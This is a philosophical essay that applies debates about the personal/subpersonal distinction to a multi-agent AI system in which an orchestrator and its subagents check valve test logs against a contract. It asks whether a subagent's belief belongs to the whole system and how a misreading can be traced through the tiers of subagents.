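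The orchestrator passes the same test. In a system like AORCHESTRA, it can't edit the file, but it can write an instruction, and it knows that a subagent with that instruction will probably make the change. It doesn't need to know the command, just as a manager can get a letter sent without knowing how to work the franking machine. The orchestrator knows what it is asking the subagent to do, unlike Descartes's soul, which was supposed to work through a gland it knew nothing about.

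This doesn't prove that A is an agent, because Hornsby's argument excludes things that lack the relevant knowledge without showing that everything with such knowledge is an agent. She could also say that A "knows" about commands only in the sense that her word processor "believes" something about capital letters. A is very different from a word processor, since it can give up a command that fails, explain why, and use what it has read in the log to choose another. But Hornsby reserves literal attributions for beings to which a full range of psychological concepts applies. Her examples of what people can do include suffering pain and feeling anger or jealousy, and it is far from clear that A can do any of these.

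### If the subagent is an agent in its own right

An autonomist could conclude that A is an agent with its own reasons. It flagged those three valves because the log recorded them as failures and the instruction was to flag failures. By the second commitment, an account of A's network could explain how A can read a log, but it would not be a better answer to why A flagged those three.

The orchestrator's reasons would be separate from A's. Suppose A misread a column of pressures and counted 3 failed valves when only 2 had failed. The orchestrator then rejects the batch because a subagent reported 3 failures and the contract allows 2, which is a sensible inference from a false report. If we treated A's reading of the log as part of the orchestrator's own thinking, we would have to say that the orchestrator misread a log it never saw.

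Given this conclusion, the autonomist can explain the whole system by its parts. The second commitment rules out answering questions about someone's reasons with impersonal facts about parts. But if A and the orchestrator are agents, facts about their reasons are not impersonal. We can say that the system rejected the batch because A counted 3 failures and the orchestrator compared that number with the limit, much as a historian explains a company's decision by what its directors thought. Hornsby doesn't consider such a case, because the parts of a person are not people.

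### If nothing in the system is a rational, sentient being

The other possible conclusion is that a delegating system has no personal level. Much of what Hornsby writes supports this. She says that we can mark out the personal level only by referring to beings of a certain kind, and she describes people as sentient and rational animals. A run of a language model is not an animal, and it may well feel nothing. Any talk of what A, the orchestrator or the whole system believes would then be "as if" talk. It could still be useful, but the system would be related to its runs as a gas is to its molecules, and an engineer could explain everything it does in terms of runs, files and code. The engineer would be right that A's reading of the log is only a step in the machinery, but the same would be true of the orchestrator's verdict on the batch.

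Hornsby allows in a footnote that there may be more than two kinds of explanation, which complicates this conclusion. Biology may have its own kind. We would then need a distinction between an animal and its parts, and the distinction between a person and her parts would be a special case of it. So something that isn't a person isn't necessarily like a gas.

Hornsby separates people from other animals on the assumption that we don't explain what animals do by the needs, desires, intentions and beliefs of an actor in an environment. The assumption is open to doubt, since most people would say that a cat scratches at the door because it wants to come in. If we accept it, the cat is sentient but we don't explain its behaviour by its reasons. Subagent A still doesn't fit this scheme, because we explain what it does by what it has read and what it is trying to do, even though it may not be sentient.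 Hornsby thinks that we see people's sentience and their rationality from a single point of view, and she doesn't discuss anything that seems to be rational without being sentient. An autonomist who denies that A has reasons on the grounds that it feels nothing therefore needs a further argument. The argument about the hand doesn't provide one, because it depends on what the soul and the bit of brain don't know, not on whether they feel anything.

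Elton's reading of Dennett leaves more room for such cases. According to Bain, Elton separates three questions about an explanation: whether it is about a whole agent or a part, whether it shows the behaviour to be reasonable, and whether the agent could give it as a justification. A plover leads a predator away from her eggs by pretending to be injured. The explanation that she does this to protect them is about the whole bird and shows her behaviour to be reasonable, but she can't give it as a justification. Elton puts such explanations at an intermediate level. Subagent A is closer to a person in this respect, because it can at least write that it flagged three valves because the log recorded them as failures. That may not be the reason it actually flagged them, however.

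Elton's Dennett also wouldn't treat sentience as a separate requirement. Bain reports that, on this view, being phenomenally conscious is being disposed to report the content of one's own beliefs and other such states. A hiker deep in conversation may adjust her step because of a stone in her shoe, but only a disposition to report the stone or the pain would make her phenomenally conscious of it. Taken literally, the view might count a subagent as conscious if its reports really express such states, which many people would regard as an objection. Bain points out that the view will seem too restrictive to anyone who shares Thomas Nagel's intuition that there is something it is like to be a bat, and he asks for a defence of the restriction.

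McDowell's frog suggests a different test. He thinks the frog literally learns things about its surroundings, although it isn't a person, because it copes with an environment. *Beyond persons* (De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, 2007) extends his point to artificial agents. Its example is a simulated agent by Randall Beer, which moves left and right along a track while circles and diamonds fall towards it. The agent has seven distance sensors and a small neural network, with five neurons between the sensors and the two motor neurons. Beer's simulation selected agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds, and after many generations the best succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time.

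Beer analysed the agent mathematically and found nothing inside it that stood for a circle or a diamond. He took this as a reason to doubt that we need notions like representation to explain behaviour. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble reply that someone with only his equations would find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to see that the agent was catching circles. We need to describe the agent in its environment before we know what the equations are meant to explain. The same seems true of A, since a reader would not learn from a complete list of the calculations in its network that A was checking valves.

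Their argument supports an agent level for something that is neither alive nor sentient, but it doesn't show that a subagent has reasons. They explain the simulated agent's move to the left by saying that a circle was falling there and that selection had favoured catching circles, but the agent could not think this itself. They claim that being a product of adaptive evolution is enough to make something an agent, but leave open whether it is necessary. Developers train a language model rather than evolve it in this way, so a subagent doesn't clearly qualify.

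If the whole system has an agent level like the frog's, McDowell's contrast applies to the buyer's claim that the AI knew about the failures as soon as A opened the log. When A read the log, that would enable the system to know, but what the system knows would depend on how it deals with the valves and the buyer. McDowell asks how the frog itself "gets into the act" when its eye signals to its brain, and we can ask the same about the system when A reports to the orchestrator. Unlike the frog's signal, which is a message only metaphorically, A's report is an English sentence that the orchestrator can read. This explains how the orchestrator gets the number, but leaves open whether anyone has told the system.

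## What follows for subagents if Drayson is right?

On Hornsby's account, a lot depends on whether subagent A is the kind of being that can have reasons. Drayson needs to settle much less to apply the distinction. In *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (2012), she argues that Dennett was separating two kinds of psychological explanation, which we can tell apart without a theory of what makes something a person. She notes in her 2024 encyclopedia entry, *Personal/subpersonal distinction*, that most cognitive scientists use "person" to mean only an individual or a cognitive system, and will credit an artificial intelligence with a personal-level capacity such as competence in a language. If we follow them, A can have a personal level even though it is not an animal and may feel nothing.

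### Horizontal and vertical explanation

When someone throws a stone and a window breaks, we can explain the breakage by the throw. Drayson calls this a horizontal explanation, because it explains an event by what happened before it. We can also explain why the glass shattered the way it did by describing its molecular structure. This is a vertical explanation, which explains a feature or capacity of a thing by its components. The names come from diagrams that run from causes on the left to effects on the right, and that put large things above the small things they consist of. The two explanations don't compete, since the structure of the glass doesn't explain why the window broke when it did.

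Everyday explanations of what people do are horizontal. For example, the woman on the platform waved because she had recognised her friend and wanted to greet him. Vertical explanations in psychology explain capacities. One of Drayson's examples is Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, which helps explain how people can follow directions or do sums in their heads. In this model, one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a central executive coordinates the two and separates relevant information from irrelevant. The psychologists apply words like "rehearses" to the components, not directly to the person.

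For Drayson, a personal explanation is a horizontal one that ascribes mental states to a whole person, and a subpersonal explanation is a vertical one that ascribes them to parts. Hornsby would reject both definitions. Drayson points out that Hornsby denies that the contrast between part and whole fully captures the distinction, and that philosophers of her school don't count explanations about parts as psychological. They also reserve the personal level for explanations that give someone's reasons, although Dennett introduced that level with the example of pain.

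### The mereological fallacy

Psychologists who want a vertical explanation seem to face a dilemma. If they describe the parts of a person in physiological terms, followers of Ryle and Wittgenstein will say they have changed the subject. If they use psychological terms, critics will accuse them of the mereological fallacy, the mistake of calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. Bennett and Hacker made this charge against neuroscientists in 2003. In a passage Drayson quotes, they write that psychological predicates "apply essentially to the whole living animal, not to its parts".

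Dennett argues that parts of the brain behave enough like a person to justify using psychological words for them. He has some support from Wittgenstein himself, who allowed us to ascribe sensations to a living human being and to whatever "resembles (behaves like)" one. Answering Bennett and Hacker in 2007, Dennett called it a surprising empirical fact that parts of our brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing". On this view, the fact that a psychologist is talking about a part doesn't show that she has committed a fallacy, because that depends on what the part does.

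Drayson separates this problem from the regress of agents within agents. If some region of the brain did do mental arithmetic, we could say so without misusing words, but we would learn nothing about how a person does it.

The defence is open to question when the part is a piece of brain. Bennett and Hacker could answer that a creature resembles a human being in the relevant way when it looks around, winces or hesitates, and that no region of the cortex does anything of the kind. The resemblance is much easier to find in a subagent such as A, which answers questions in sentences, notices errors in its own work and may run on the same model as the orchestrator. Anyone willing to say that the whole system believes something can hardly refuse to say the same of A merely because A is a part. Bennett and Hacker would refuse in both cases, since neither A nor the system is a living animal, but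 that objection is not about parts and wholes.

The buyer risks the opposite mistake when she credits the whole system with what A has read. A law firm doesn't speak Portuguese just because one of its clerks does, though it may be able to answer a letter in Portuguese if that clerk receives it.

### Why there may be no subpersonal states

Philosophers now apply "personal" and "subpersonal" to states, events, processes, mechanisms and facts as well as to explanations. Drayson argues that distinguishing personal from subpersonal explanations does not by itself commit us to the same distinction between any of these other things. We can explain people's actions by citing their beliefs without supposing that a belief is an item inside them. Helen Steward, for example, thinks that everyday psychology is usually committed only to abstract entities, so that to believe something is to stand in a certain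 relation to a proposition. We can also give subpersonal explanations without believing in subpersonal psychological states. John Bickle thinks that neuroscientists can discard such explanations once they have used them to work out where in the brain to look.

To get from claims about explanations to claims about states, we have to add some metaphysics. William Lycan holds that being in a mental state is having the right state of affairs obtain in one or more of one's "appropriate homunctional departments or subagencies", where a homunctional department is one of the small agents into which psychologists divide a person. Jerry Fodor holds that having a belief is being in a computational relation to an internal representation. On both views, when we say that a woman believes it is raining, we refer to the same state that a psychologist refers to in describing one of her subsystems. The two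 kinds of explanation are then about one state, which Drayson compares to physicists describing the same system in classical or statistical mechanics. She finds it troubling that philosophers with views like these still sort states into personal and subpersonal, when their own theories leave no such difference.

Lycan was writing about human minds, but his formula applies almost word for word to a delegating system. If the system's believing something consists in one of its subagencies being in the right state, then the system might believe that 3 valves failed as soon as A reads the log. But if only the orchestrator is the appropriate subagency for beliefs about the batch, the system doesn't believe it until A reports. A follower of Lycan would have to decide which subagency is appropriate by asking what role belief plays in such a system. Calling A's state subpersonal would not settle the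 question, because on Lycan's theory every belief is a state of some subagency.

### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

When philosophers call a state subpersonal, they usually mean something like a stored rule of grammar or a stage in early vision. Drayson thinks they are using Dennett's word for a distinction that Stich drew in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Stich used "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause our beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

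A speaker with no training in grammar can hear a new sentence and judge at once that it is grammatical, but she can't say how she knows. Stich supposes that her mind stores information about the grammar of her language, and that her judgement draws on it. His example from vision comes from experiments in which Bela Julesz showed viewers two patterns of random dots, one to each eye. Identical patterns looked flat, but when Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The viewer's visual system must have registered the shift, but the viewer knew only that some dots looked nearer than others.

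Stich thinks we refuse to call such states beliefs for two reasons. First, we lack access to them, whereas a normal, cooperative adult will generally tell us what she believes if we ask, and she will be conscious of believing it. Second, these states are inferentially isolated, while beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If your mind stores that rule and uses it whenever you listen to someone, you still will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A linguist who shares your belief and also believes that English has the rule will probably draw that conclusion.

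Access and integration usually go together, and Stich suspects this is no accident, though he can't say why. A later essay, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical case in which they separate. In it, you can bring the rule to mind and would judge that it holds, but you are not disposed to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. We may need to separate access and integration for language models too. Nobody has established that a subagent is conscious of anything, so we can't assume that A has access to its states in Stich's full sense. We can still find out whether A will state the number of failures when asked, and we can test integration by telling A what the contract allows and seeing what it concludes.

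A's belief that 3 valves failed should do well on both tests. A will give the number if asked. It can also conclude that the batch fails if it is told that the contract allows 2 failures, and work out that three replacement valves will cost £120 if it is told that one costs £40. To read the log, A depends on activity in its network that picks out the pressure column, but it probably can't report that activity or use it to work out anything else. In Stich's terms, A's belief is doxastic and the activity is subdoxastic.

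An engineer might object that A's network draws inferences at every layer, so all its intermediate states should count as beliefs. Gilbert Harman made a similar argument about perception. He held that we infer how things look from the stimulation of our retinas and that only beliefs can take part in inference, so retinal stimulations must be beliefs. Stich accepts that even the earliest stages of perception may involve inference, but he would rather give up the principle that only beliefs take part in it. He also notes that Harman could not say what the perceiver is supposed to believe. It can't be that her retina is receiving a certain pattern of light, because most people know nothing about such patterns. The engineer would have the same difficulty saying what A believes about the activity of its own layers.

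Stich's distinction is harder to apply to the whole system. Before A reports, the number is as isolated from the orchestrator as the displacement of the dots was from Julesz's viewers. But Stich pictured a single integrated body of beliefs, surrounded by specialised subsystems whose information can be used in only a few ways. The valve system has four contexts, each well integrated within itself and largely cut off from the others, so we have to specify which context a state is integrated with.

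### Two explanations of one belief

Someone who wants to know why A wrote its report can give a horizontal explanation:

*The orchestrator asked subagent A to check the test log. A opened the log, counted the failures and came to believe that 3 valves had failed. It was trying to do what the orchestrator had asked, so it reported "3 valves failed".*

Someone who wants to know how the system is able to audit contracts at all can give a vertical explanation:

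*The system can check a batch against a contract because it divides the work. One subagent finds out how many valves failed, a second finds out how many failures the contract allows, a third checks the dates, and the orchestrator compares the results. Subagent A's part is to form a belief about the number of failures and pass it on. With this batch, it formed the belief that 3 valves had failed.*

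The horizontal explanation treats A as a whole agent and explains something that happened on one occasion, whereas the vertical explanation treats A as a component and explains what the system could do with any batch. A's belief about this batch matters to the vertical explanation only as an example of what A contributes. But both explanations involve the same belief, which is in the same context and causes the same sentence.

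So we can't answer "Is A's belief personal or subpersonal?" as it stands, because it combines a question about us with a question about the state. The first is whether someone is explaining what A did or what the system can do. Both explanations are available, and the choice between them depends on what we want to know. The second is how freely the state can enter into reasoning, and in which run. That depends on how the system works, and an engineer can investigate it.

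| State | Can we cite it to explain why A wrote its report? | Can we cite it to explain how the system audits contracts? | Where is it free to enter into reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's belief that 3 valves failed | Yes | Yes | In A; in the orchestrator only once A has reported |
| A's belief that one valve held too little pressure | Yes, since A counted that valve as a failure | Yes | In A only, because the report leaves it out |
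| The activity in A's network that picks out the pressure column | Not in an everyday explanation | Yes | Nowhere, though A depends on it to read the log |

The engineer who compared A's reading of the log to the activity of the fusiform gyrus was giving part of a vertical explanation, and she was right that A's reading is a step in how the system works. She also said that the reading is not a belief of the system as a whole. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from A being part of the system.

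Drayson shows how easily philosophers confuse the two questions. José Bermúdez describes Fodor's theory as a hypothesis about "subpersonal cognitive architecture", meaning that it divides the mind into computational subsystems. In his next sentence, he says that subpersonal states are insulated from the conscious processes in which we evaluate and criticise our own thinking. This is true of subdoxastic states, but not of every state a subsystem can be in. He concludes that Fodor's theory can't account for our ability to evaluate our thoughts, and Drayson replies that the argument is invalid because "subpersonal" changes meaning partway through.

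An engineer would make the same mistake if she argued that A's belief is subpersonal because A is a component, that subpersonal states are cut off from reasoning, and that the system therefore can't reason from what A has found. Before A reports, her conclusion is true of the orchestrator, but only because the orchestrator hasn't yet received the number. Once A reports, the conclusion is false, even though A is still a component.

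### Sorting statements by what they are about

Dänzer, in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023), agrees with Drayson that the distinction applies to descriptions and explanations, not to states. But Dänzer thinks she was wrong to define it by the contrast between horizontal and vertical. We might explain Paul's ability to identify flying mammals by saying that he knows bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. This is surely a personal-level explanation, though it mentions nothing that happened before Paul had the ability. Cognitive scientists also give horizontal explanations that are entirely about parts, such as an explanation of how a series of subsystems in a listener's mind produces a representation of what a speaker said.

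The valve system provides similar cases. "The orchestrator can tell that the batch fails because it knows that 3 valves failed and that the contract allows 2" explains an ability by what the orchestrator knows at the time. "The number entered A's context because the code opened the log and copied its text there" describes a sequence of events, but it sounds like an engineer describing machinery. Dänzer would classify each explanation by the statements in it. There are four combinations, because both the thing explained and the thing that explains it can be at either level. This correction doesn't affect what Drayson says about states, because the vertical explanation of the audit still mentions the same belief as the horizontal explanation of the report.

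Dänzer also separates thick versions of the distinction from thin ones. A thick version builds in a disputed theory. When Hornsby calls an explanation personal, for example, she implies that nobody could derive it from facts about parts. A thin version leaves such matters open, so people can agree on what they are disagreeing about. An autonomist and a functionalist, who defines mental states by the role they play, could then both ask how the buyer's talk of what the system knows relates to the engineer's talk of contexts and code.

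A thin version of the distinction is hard to state. Mental words don't mark a statement as personal-level, because psychologists also apply them to parts of a person. Grammatical subject doesn't settle the level either, since "Paul is in such-and-such a neural state" has Paul as its subject but is about his brain. Dänzer considers sorting statements by what they are about, but finds a problem with this too. Some functionalists think that "Paul believes that snow is white" means the same as a statement about Paul's internal organisation. If they are right, one statement would belong to both levels.

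Dänzer's solution is to classify statements by what they are *transparently* about. A statement is transparently about a subject if this is obvious to anyone who fully understands the statement and grasps the concept of that subject. It is at the personal level if it is transparently about a person's mental events (including states and processes) or intentional actions, and at the subpersonal level if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation. Statements about what a person believes stay at the personal level even if functionalists are right that beliefs are a matter of internal organisation, because this is not obvious to everyone who understands the word "believes". The test has some odd results, such as classifying "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as subpersonal, which Dänzer accepts in order to keep the definition simple and neutral.

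We can try the test on three sentences about the valve system, putting the whole system in the place of the person:

1. "The system believes that 3 valves failed."
2. "The system has a subagent with the number 3 in its context."
3. "Subagent A believes that 3 valves failed."

Sentence 1 is at the personal level, because anyone who understands it can see that it ascribes a belief to the system. The test doesn't establish whether the sentence is true, since a statement can be about a belief that nobody holds, just as it can be about Pegasus. Sentence 2 has the same grammatical subject but is at the subpersonal level, because it obviously describes how the system is organised. In claiming that the AI knew as soon as A opened the log, the buyer in effect infers sentence 1 from sentence 2. The test shows that this inference needs a defence, and a functionalist might offer one by arguing that having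 such a subagent is enough for the system to believe something.

If we take the system as the whole, sentence 3 is at the subpersonal level even though it contains the word "believes", because nobody can understand what a subagent is without knowing that it is part of a larger system. If we take A as the whole instead, the same sentence is at the personal level. Dänzer didn't have to consider this, because nobody doubts which whole a sentence about Paul concerns. With a delegating system, we have to specify the whole before we can apply the test.

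### Did Dennett leave room for autonomism?

Drayson claims to recover the distinction Dennett actually drew. She thinks Hornsby and McDowell were instead using Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between a "space of reasons", where norms of rationality apply, and a "space of causes". Marko Jurjako challenged this at ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), he argues that Dennett's 1969 book supports both autonomist and non-autonomist readings, because Dennett related the two levels differently in different cases.

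Dennett wrote like an autonomist about pain, as in the example of the burnt hand, but like a functionalist about reasons. He held that something is my real reason for an action because one of the information-processing events that caused the action had that reason as its content. He took a third approach to awareness, proposing to replace the ordinary word with two technical terms. Both terms apply to whole persons, but we decide whether they apply by looking at what happens inside the person. A person is aware₁ of something only if it is available to the part of her that produces speech, but she can be aware₂ of it without this.

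Jurjako concludes that Hornsby and Drayson share one distinction but give competing accounts of how its two sides are related. This seems right, and a thin version of the distinction, like Dänzer's, shows how they can share it. Hornsby can agree that "she is in pain" is about a woman and that a sentence about her nerves is about a part of her, yet deny that the second could ever take the place of the first. Dänzer adds another historical objection, to Drayson's claim that Dennett introduced the distinction to defend psychologists who treated subsystems as little agents. In 1969 Dennett firmly rejected that practice and allowed only that events in the nervous system could have content, though he had accepted the practice by 1978.

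Drayson can concede much of this. She accepts that the 1969 book contains passages that attracted the autonomists, and her main point is that the distinction itself is neutral about how the levels are related. Her argument about states rests on what follows if we identify beliefs with states of parts, not on Dennett's intentions. But the objection does limit what she can claim for that argument, because Hornsby rejects the identification. If autonomism is a legitimate account of the distinction, we can't assume that A's belief is the same thing as the number being in A's context and guiding what A writes. The engineer and the buyer might then be talking about different things even when both mention what A found in the log.

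Dennett's treatment of awareness suggests another way to deal with the buyer's claim that the AI knew. An engineer could replace "knew" with two terms that apply to the whole system, instead of asking whether the word is correct. The first term would require that the information has reached the run that writes to the buyer. The second would require only that some run has the information and can act on it. When A had opened the log but not yet reported, the system knew about the failures only in the second sense.

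## Does the distinction hold when a part is as capable as the whole?

Dennett, Hornsby and Drayson all wrote about people, whose parts are much less capable than they are. No region of the woman's brain could meet a friend on a platform and chat about school. A delegating system can be different, because the orchestrator and its subagents can all run on the same model. A subagent with the same context and tools as the orchestrator can do whatever the orchestrator can, including starting its own subagents if the designers allow it.

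A subagent as capable as the whole system raises two difficulties. Explaining the system by its subagents may leave its intelligence as puzzling as before. Whether a state counts as personal or subpersonal may also depend on which system we treat as the whole.

### What an equally capable part explains

If we explain an intelligent agent by intelligent agents inside it, we then have to explain those agents, and so on. Dennett stopped this regress by requiring the members of each team to be less intelligent than the agent they make up. Suppose the buyer asks how the system can understand a test log, and an engineer answers that subagent A reads it. If A runs the same model as the orchestrator, the orchestrator could have read the log itself. The buyer has learned which part of the system read the log, but not how any part can read.

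The regress ends in the simple calculations of A's network, but the step from the system to A brings us no closer to them. If A passed the log to a helper running the same model, that would add a second step that also brought us no closer.

The division of labour still explains other things, such as how the system can check a log too long for one context, or why it finishes sooner when three runs work at once. These explanations don't depend on how capable the members are. Similarly, a historian can explain how a ministry answers a thousand letters a day by describing how the clerks share the work, even if they are as capable as the minister.

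Dennett's requirement makes more sense if we apply it to how much intelligence a job takes, rather than how much the part doing it has. If the log is a tidy spreadsheet, a short script could count the failures, so the engineer's explanation does break the audit into simpler jobs, even though A is capable of much more. If the log consists of testers' handwritten remarks, counting the failures takes a general understanding of language, which is the ability the buyer wanted explained.

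### A third tier

Now suppose the log is long and A starts two helpers, A1 and A2. A1 reads the entries for valves 1 to 20 and reports 1 failure. A2 reads the entries for valves 21 to 40 and reports 2. A adds the numbers and reports "3 valves failed", as before, so the orchestrator can't tell from the report whether A had help.

A is now to its helpers what the orchestrator is to A. It wrote their instructions and reads their reports, but doesn't see their transcripts. A and its helpers, A1 and A2, form a team within the whole system. The helpers are not parts of A's run, just as A is not part of the orchestrator's.

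| What we take as the whole | A statement at the personal level | A statement at the subpersonal level |
|---|---|---|
| Helper A1 | A1 believes that 1 valve failed. | A1's network picks out the pressure column. |
| Subagent A | A believes that 3 valves failed. | A's network picks out the two numbers to add. |
| A's team | The team believes that 3 valves failed. | A1 believes that 1 valve failed. |
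| The whole system | The system believes that the batch does not meet the contract. | A believes that 3 valves failed. |

Someone who doubts that teams or systems believe anything will think some of these statements are false, but that doesn't change which level each statement belongs to. The beliefs of A and A1 each appear in both columns. The woman on the platform is an agent and her fusiform gyrus is a component, so nobody has to choose whether to treat either one as an agent or a component. A, however, is both an agent and a component of what may be a larger agent.

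Like many useful words, "subpersonal" is relative. A sergeant is a superior to his privates and a subordinate to his captain, and this confuses nobody. But a conclusion drawn from the word "subpersonal" may be safe when there is only one whole to consider and wrong when there are several.

Rupert's *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level* lists features that philosophers have treated as signs of the personal level, such as being conscious, involving a first-person perspective, and belonging to a whole organism. His *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* adds others, including rational coherence and the ability to misrepresent the world. These features tend to occur together in a person, and a stage in early vision has few of them. A's belief has only some of them. It can misrepresent the valves, and A can offer it as a reason for what it wrote, but it is not a state of an organism, and nobody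 knows whether it is conscious. Calling the belief subpersonal means that it belongs to a component of the system, and leaves open which of these other features it has.

### Rupert's mind without levels

Rupert would drop the distinction. He argues that there is no personal level, either as a separate layer of reality or as an independent way of explaining behaviour that helps scientists. In his view, the best models of intelligent behaviour often combine states that philosophers call personal, such as a memory of one's own past, with states they call subpersonal. These states contribute in varying proportions, and one may strengthen or weaken the effect of another. The models work without sorting the states into two levels, so Rupert describes the mind as "flattened from above".

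Rupert doesn't deny that people have beliefs. If the best models of behaviour include beliefs, then beliefs exist, but on the same level as everything else in those models. He prefers to give up the words "personal" and "subpersonal" rather than call all mental states subpersonal, because without a personal level there is nothing for the subpersonal to be below.

Rupert argues against what he calls the Received View, on which philosophers establish facts about persons by introspection, common sense or conceptual analysis, and cognitive scientists then look for the mechanisms behind them. He objects that other sciences don't work this way. Physicists class two systems as harmonic oscillators because equations of the same form describe both, not because the systems fit an everyday idea of oscillation. He has also found no case in which cognitive scientists rejected an otherwise better model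 because it conflicted with armchair claims about the personal level.

Rupert denies that a personal level follows from the fact that a whole person has properties her parts lack. A body has a height, whereas an arm has only a length, and nobody infers a new level of reality from that. Counting subjects doesn't commit experimenters to a personal level either, because they only need to know which organism produced which piece of data.

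Rupert restricts his claims to humans, but his view fits a delegating system fairly well. An engineer who wants to predict when the valve system will reject a good batch might build a model from the length of the log, A's belief about the number of failures, the wording of A's report, and the amount of other text in the orchestrator's context. Only one of these is a belief, and labelling it "personal" or "subpersonal" would not improve her predictions. On Rupert's view, A's belief is real if the best models include it, and there is no further question about its level.

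The most serious objection is about what entitles the engineer to call that item a belief. *A plea for a more dialectical relationship between personal and subpersonal levels* (2014) raises this problem for any approach that starts from unconscious mechanisms and denies the primacy of the personal level. Anyone taking such an approach has to explain when a mechanism's state should be called mental, and may be unable to do so without the everyday concepts the approach was meant to replace. The log in A's context contains the number 3 in many places, such as dates and serial numbers. We call one occurrence a belief because A as a whole relies on it in reasoning and will state it if asked. Rupert could accept this description as a start and revise it in light of later models, but he would still have to mention A as a whole, not only the items in its context.

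### Westfall's everyday kinds

In *Constructing Persons*, Westfall thinks that we can keep a distinction between personal and subpersonal states if we stop looking for one feature that all personal states share. People have beliefs, pains, moods, skills and character traits. Consciousness may make a pain personal, but a character trait need not be conscious. A functionalist might define each kind of state by its role, but would then have a long list of roles and no explanation of why these, and not others, belong to the person. Westfall calls this the plurality problem.

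Westfall's solution is that a psychological state is personal if it belongs to a kind we recognise in folk psychology, our everyday ability to understand one another, which already covers beliefs, moods, skills and traits. He compares the personal level to money. A piece of metal is a dime because of how the mint produced it, but it can be one only because people accept rules about what counts as money. Similarly, folk psychology determines which kinds of state count as personal, though personal states are still real, as money is.

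This claim isn't empty, though it may sound like saying that we ascribe to people what we ascribe to people, because a claim of this form can be false. Westfall points out that the parallel claim about water is false, since chemistry makes something water whatever we think about it.

Westfall also rejects Drayson's case against applying the distinction to states. If Fodor is right that beliefs are states of an internal system, some subpersonal states are also personal, but others are only subpersonal. Westfall doubts that Stich's terms, "doxastic" and "subdoxastic", can replace the distinction, because skills and traits are neither beliefs nor things that one infers from. A's skill at reading logs, or a tendency to double-check its counts, would be similarly hard to classify in Stich's terms.

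A's belief that 3 valves failed clearly passes Westfall's test, because belief is a very ordinary kind. The activity that picks out the pressure column fails it. Westfall also counts an explanation as personal if it relies on everyday kinds, so even an account of how the system audits contracts would be personal to the extent that it cites what A believes. Drayson would call that account subpersonal.

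However, a belief can pass the test without being the whole system's. When the woman's friend looks up her train, his belief that it leaves from platform 4 is of an everyday kind, but it is still his. The test was never meant for parts with ordinary beliefs of their own. This problem doesn't show up in Westfall's main example, where the visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption is not the perceiver's own, even if she happens to believe the same thing, and the test gives the right answer because the assumption isn't of an everyday kind.

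Westfall could reply that everyday psychology also identifies who has the beliefs. He describes a theory on which we understand people by building mental models of them. The buyer may well build one model of "the AI" while the engineer builds a separate model of each run, but then we need to know whose model to follow. Westfall accepts that the personal level might vary between cultures if one of them lacked a kind such as belief. But the buyer and the engineer have the same kinds and disagree about who has the belief, so the variation he allows for doesn't settle whose model to follow.

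### Asking for grounds

A third approach starts from what we want to know. Marko Jurjako and Sam Wilkinson offer a pragmatist account in *The personal and the subpersonal* (2025), which Jurjako cites in *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*. Wilkinson's earlier paper, *Levels and kinds of explanation* (2014), shows one way to tie the two levels to two kinds of question, though the later account may take a different form.

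If someone asks why you thought James was at home, you might say that you saw his car in the driveway. Describing light hitting your retina wouldn't answer the question, because the person wants to know your grounds for the belief, and events in the retina are not the right sort of thing to be grounds. They help explain how your visual system works, which is a different question. Similarly, a doctor can ask how brain damage has disrupted the thinking of someone with the Capgras delusion, who believes that an impostor has replaced a person close to her. The doctor can also ask on what grounds the patient believes this, and the damage can't be the answer to that question.

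We can ask both what grounds A has for believing that 3 valves failed and how its network produced that number. Its grounds are its helpers' reports, or the log entries if it worked alone. On this approach, A's belief counts as personal when we ask about A's grounds, and as part of a mechanism when we ask how the system came to print a particular verdict.

But between an orchestrator and its subagents, the personal and subpersonal explanations involve the same facts. If the orchestrator believes that 3 valves failed because subagent A reported it, A's report is both the orchestrator's reason for the belief and part of the process that produced it. Neither a retina nor a damaged region of the brain can supply a reason.

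Someone can also ask for grounds when there are none to give. Before A reports, the buyer might ask what grounds "the AI" has for believing that 3 valves failed. Her question assumes that there is one believer and that it already has the belief. Her interest in the answer doesn't make either assumption true, so a pragmatist needs another way to tell which questions are well posed.

### Tracing a mistake through the tiers

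Relative levels are still useful when something goes wrong. Suppose that only 2 valves failed, but A2 misread the log entry for valve 31, so the orchestrator rejected a batch that meets the contract. An engineer can trace the error one level at a time. The orchestrator rejected the batch because A reported 3 failures and B reported a limit of 2. A reported 3 failures because its helpers reported 1 and 2. A2 reported 2 because it took the log to show low pressure for valves 27 and 31.

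At each tier, the engineer treated a run as a whole with grounds for what it wrote, then treated the next run down as the component that supplied those grounds. When she reaches A2's misreading, she has to ask what caused it instead of what grounds A2 had. She might find that the log's columns were out of line, or that the model often loses its place in long tables. With a person, we change questions in this way as soon as we turn from the person to their parts, but the engineer does so only after three runs.

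De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble hold that a complete account of any agent, biological or artificial, must cover both how the agent deals with its environment and the machinery that makes this possible. The environment also differs at each tier. A2 deals with half a log, A with two short reports, and the orchestrator with three reports and a buyer. An engineer who ignored this might blame A for misreading the log, when A had seen only the two reports.

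Rupert could accept the engineer's method and say that she has only recorded which state belongs to which run, as experimenters record which subject gave which answer. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat the levels as layers of reality. The objection is less of a problem for Dänzer, who applies the distinction to descriptions. A description of A can change level when we change which system we count as the whole, even if nothing in A changes.

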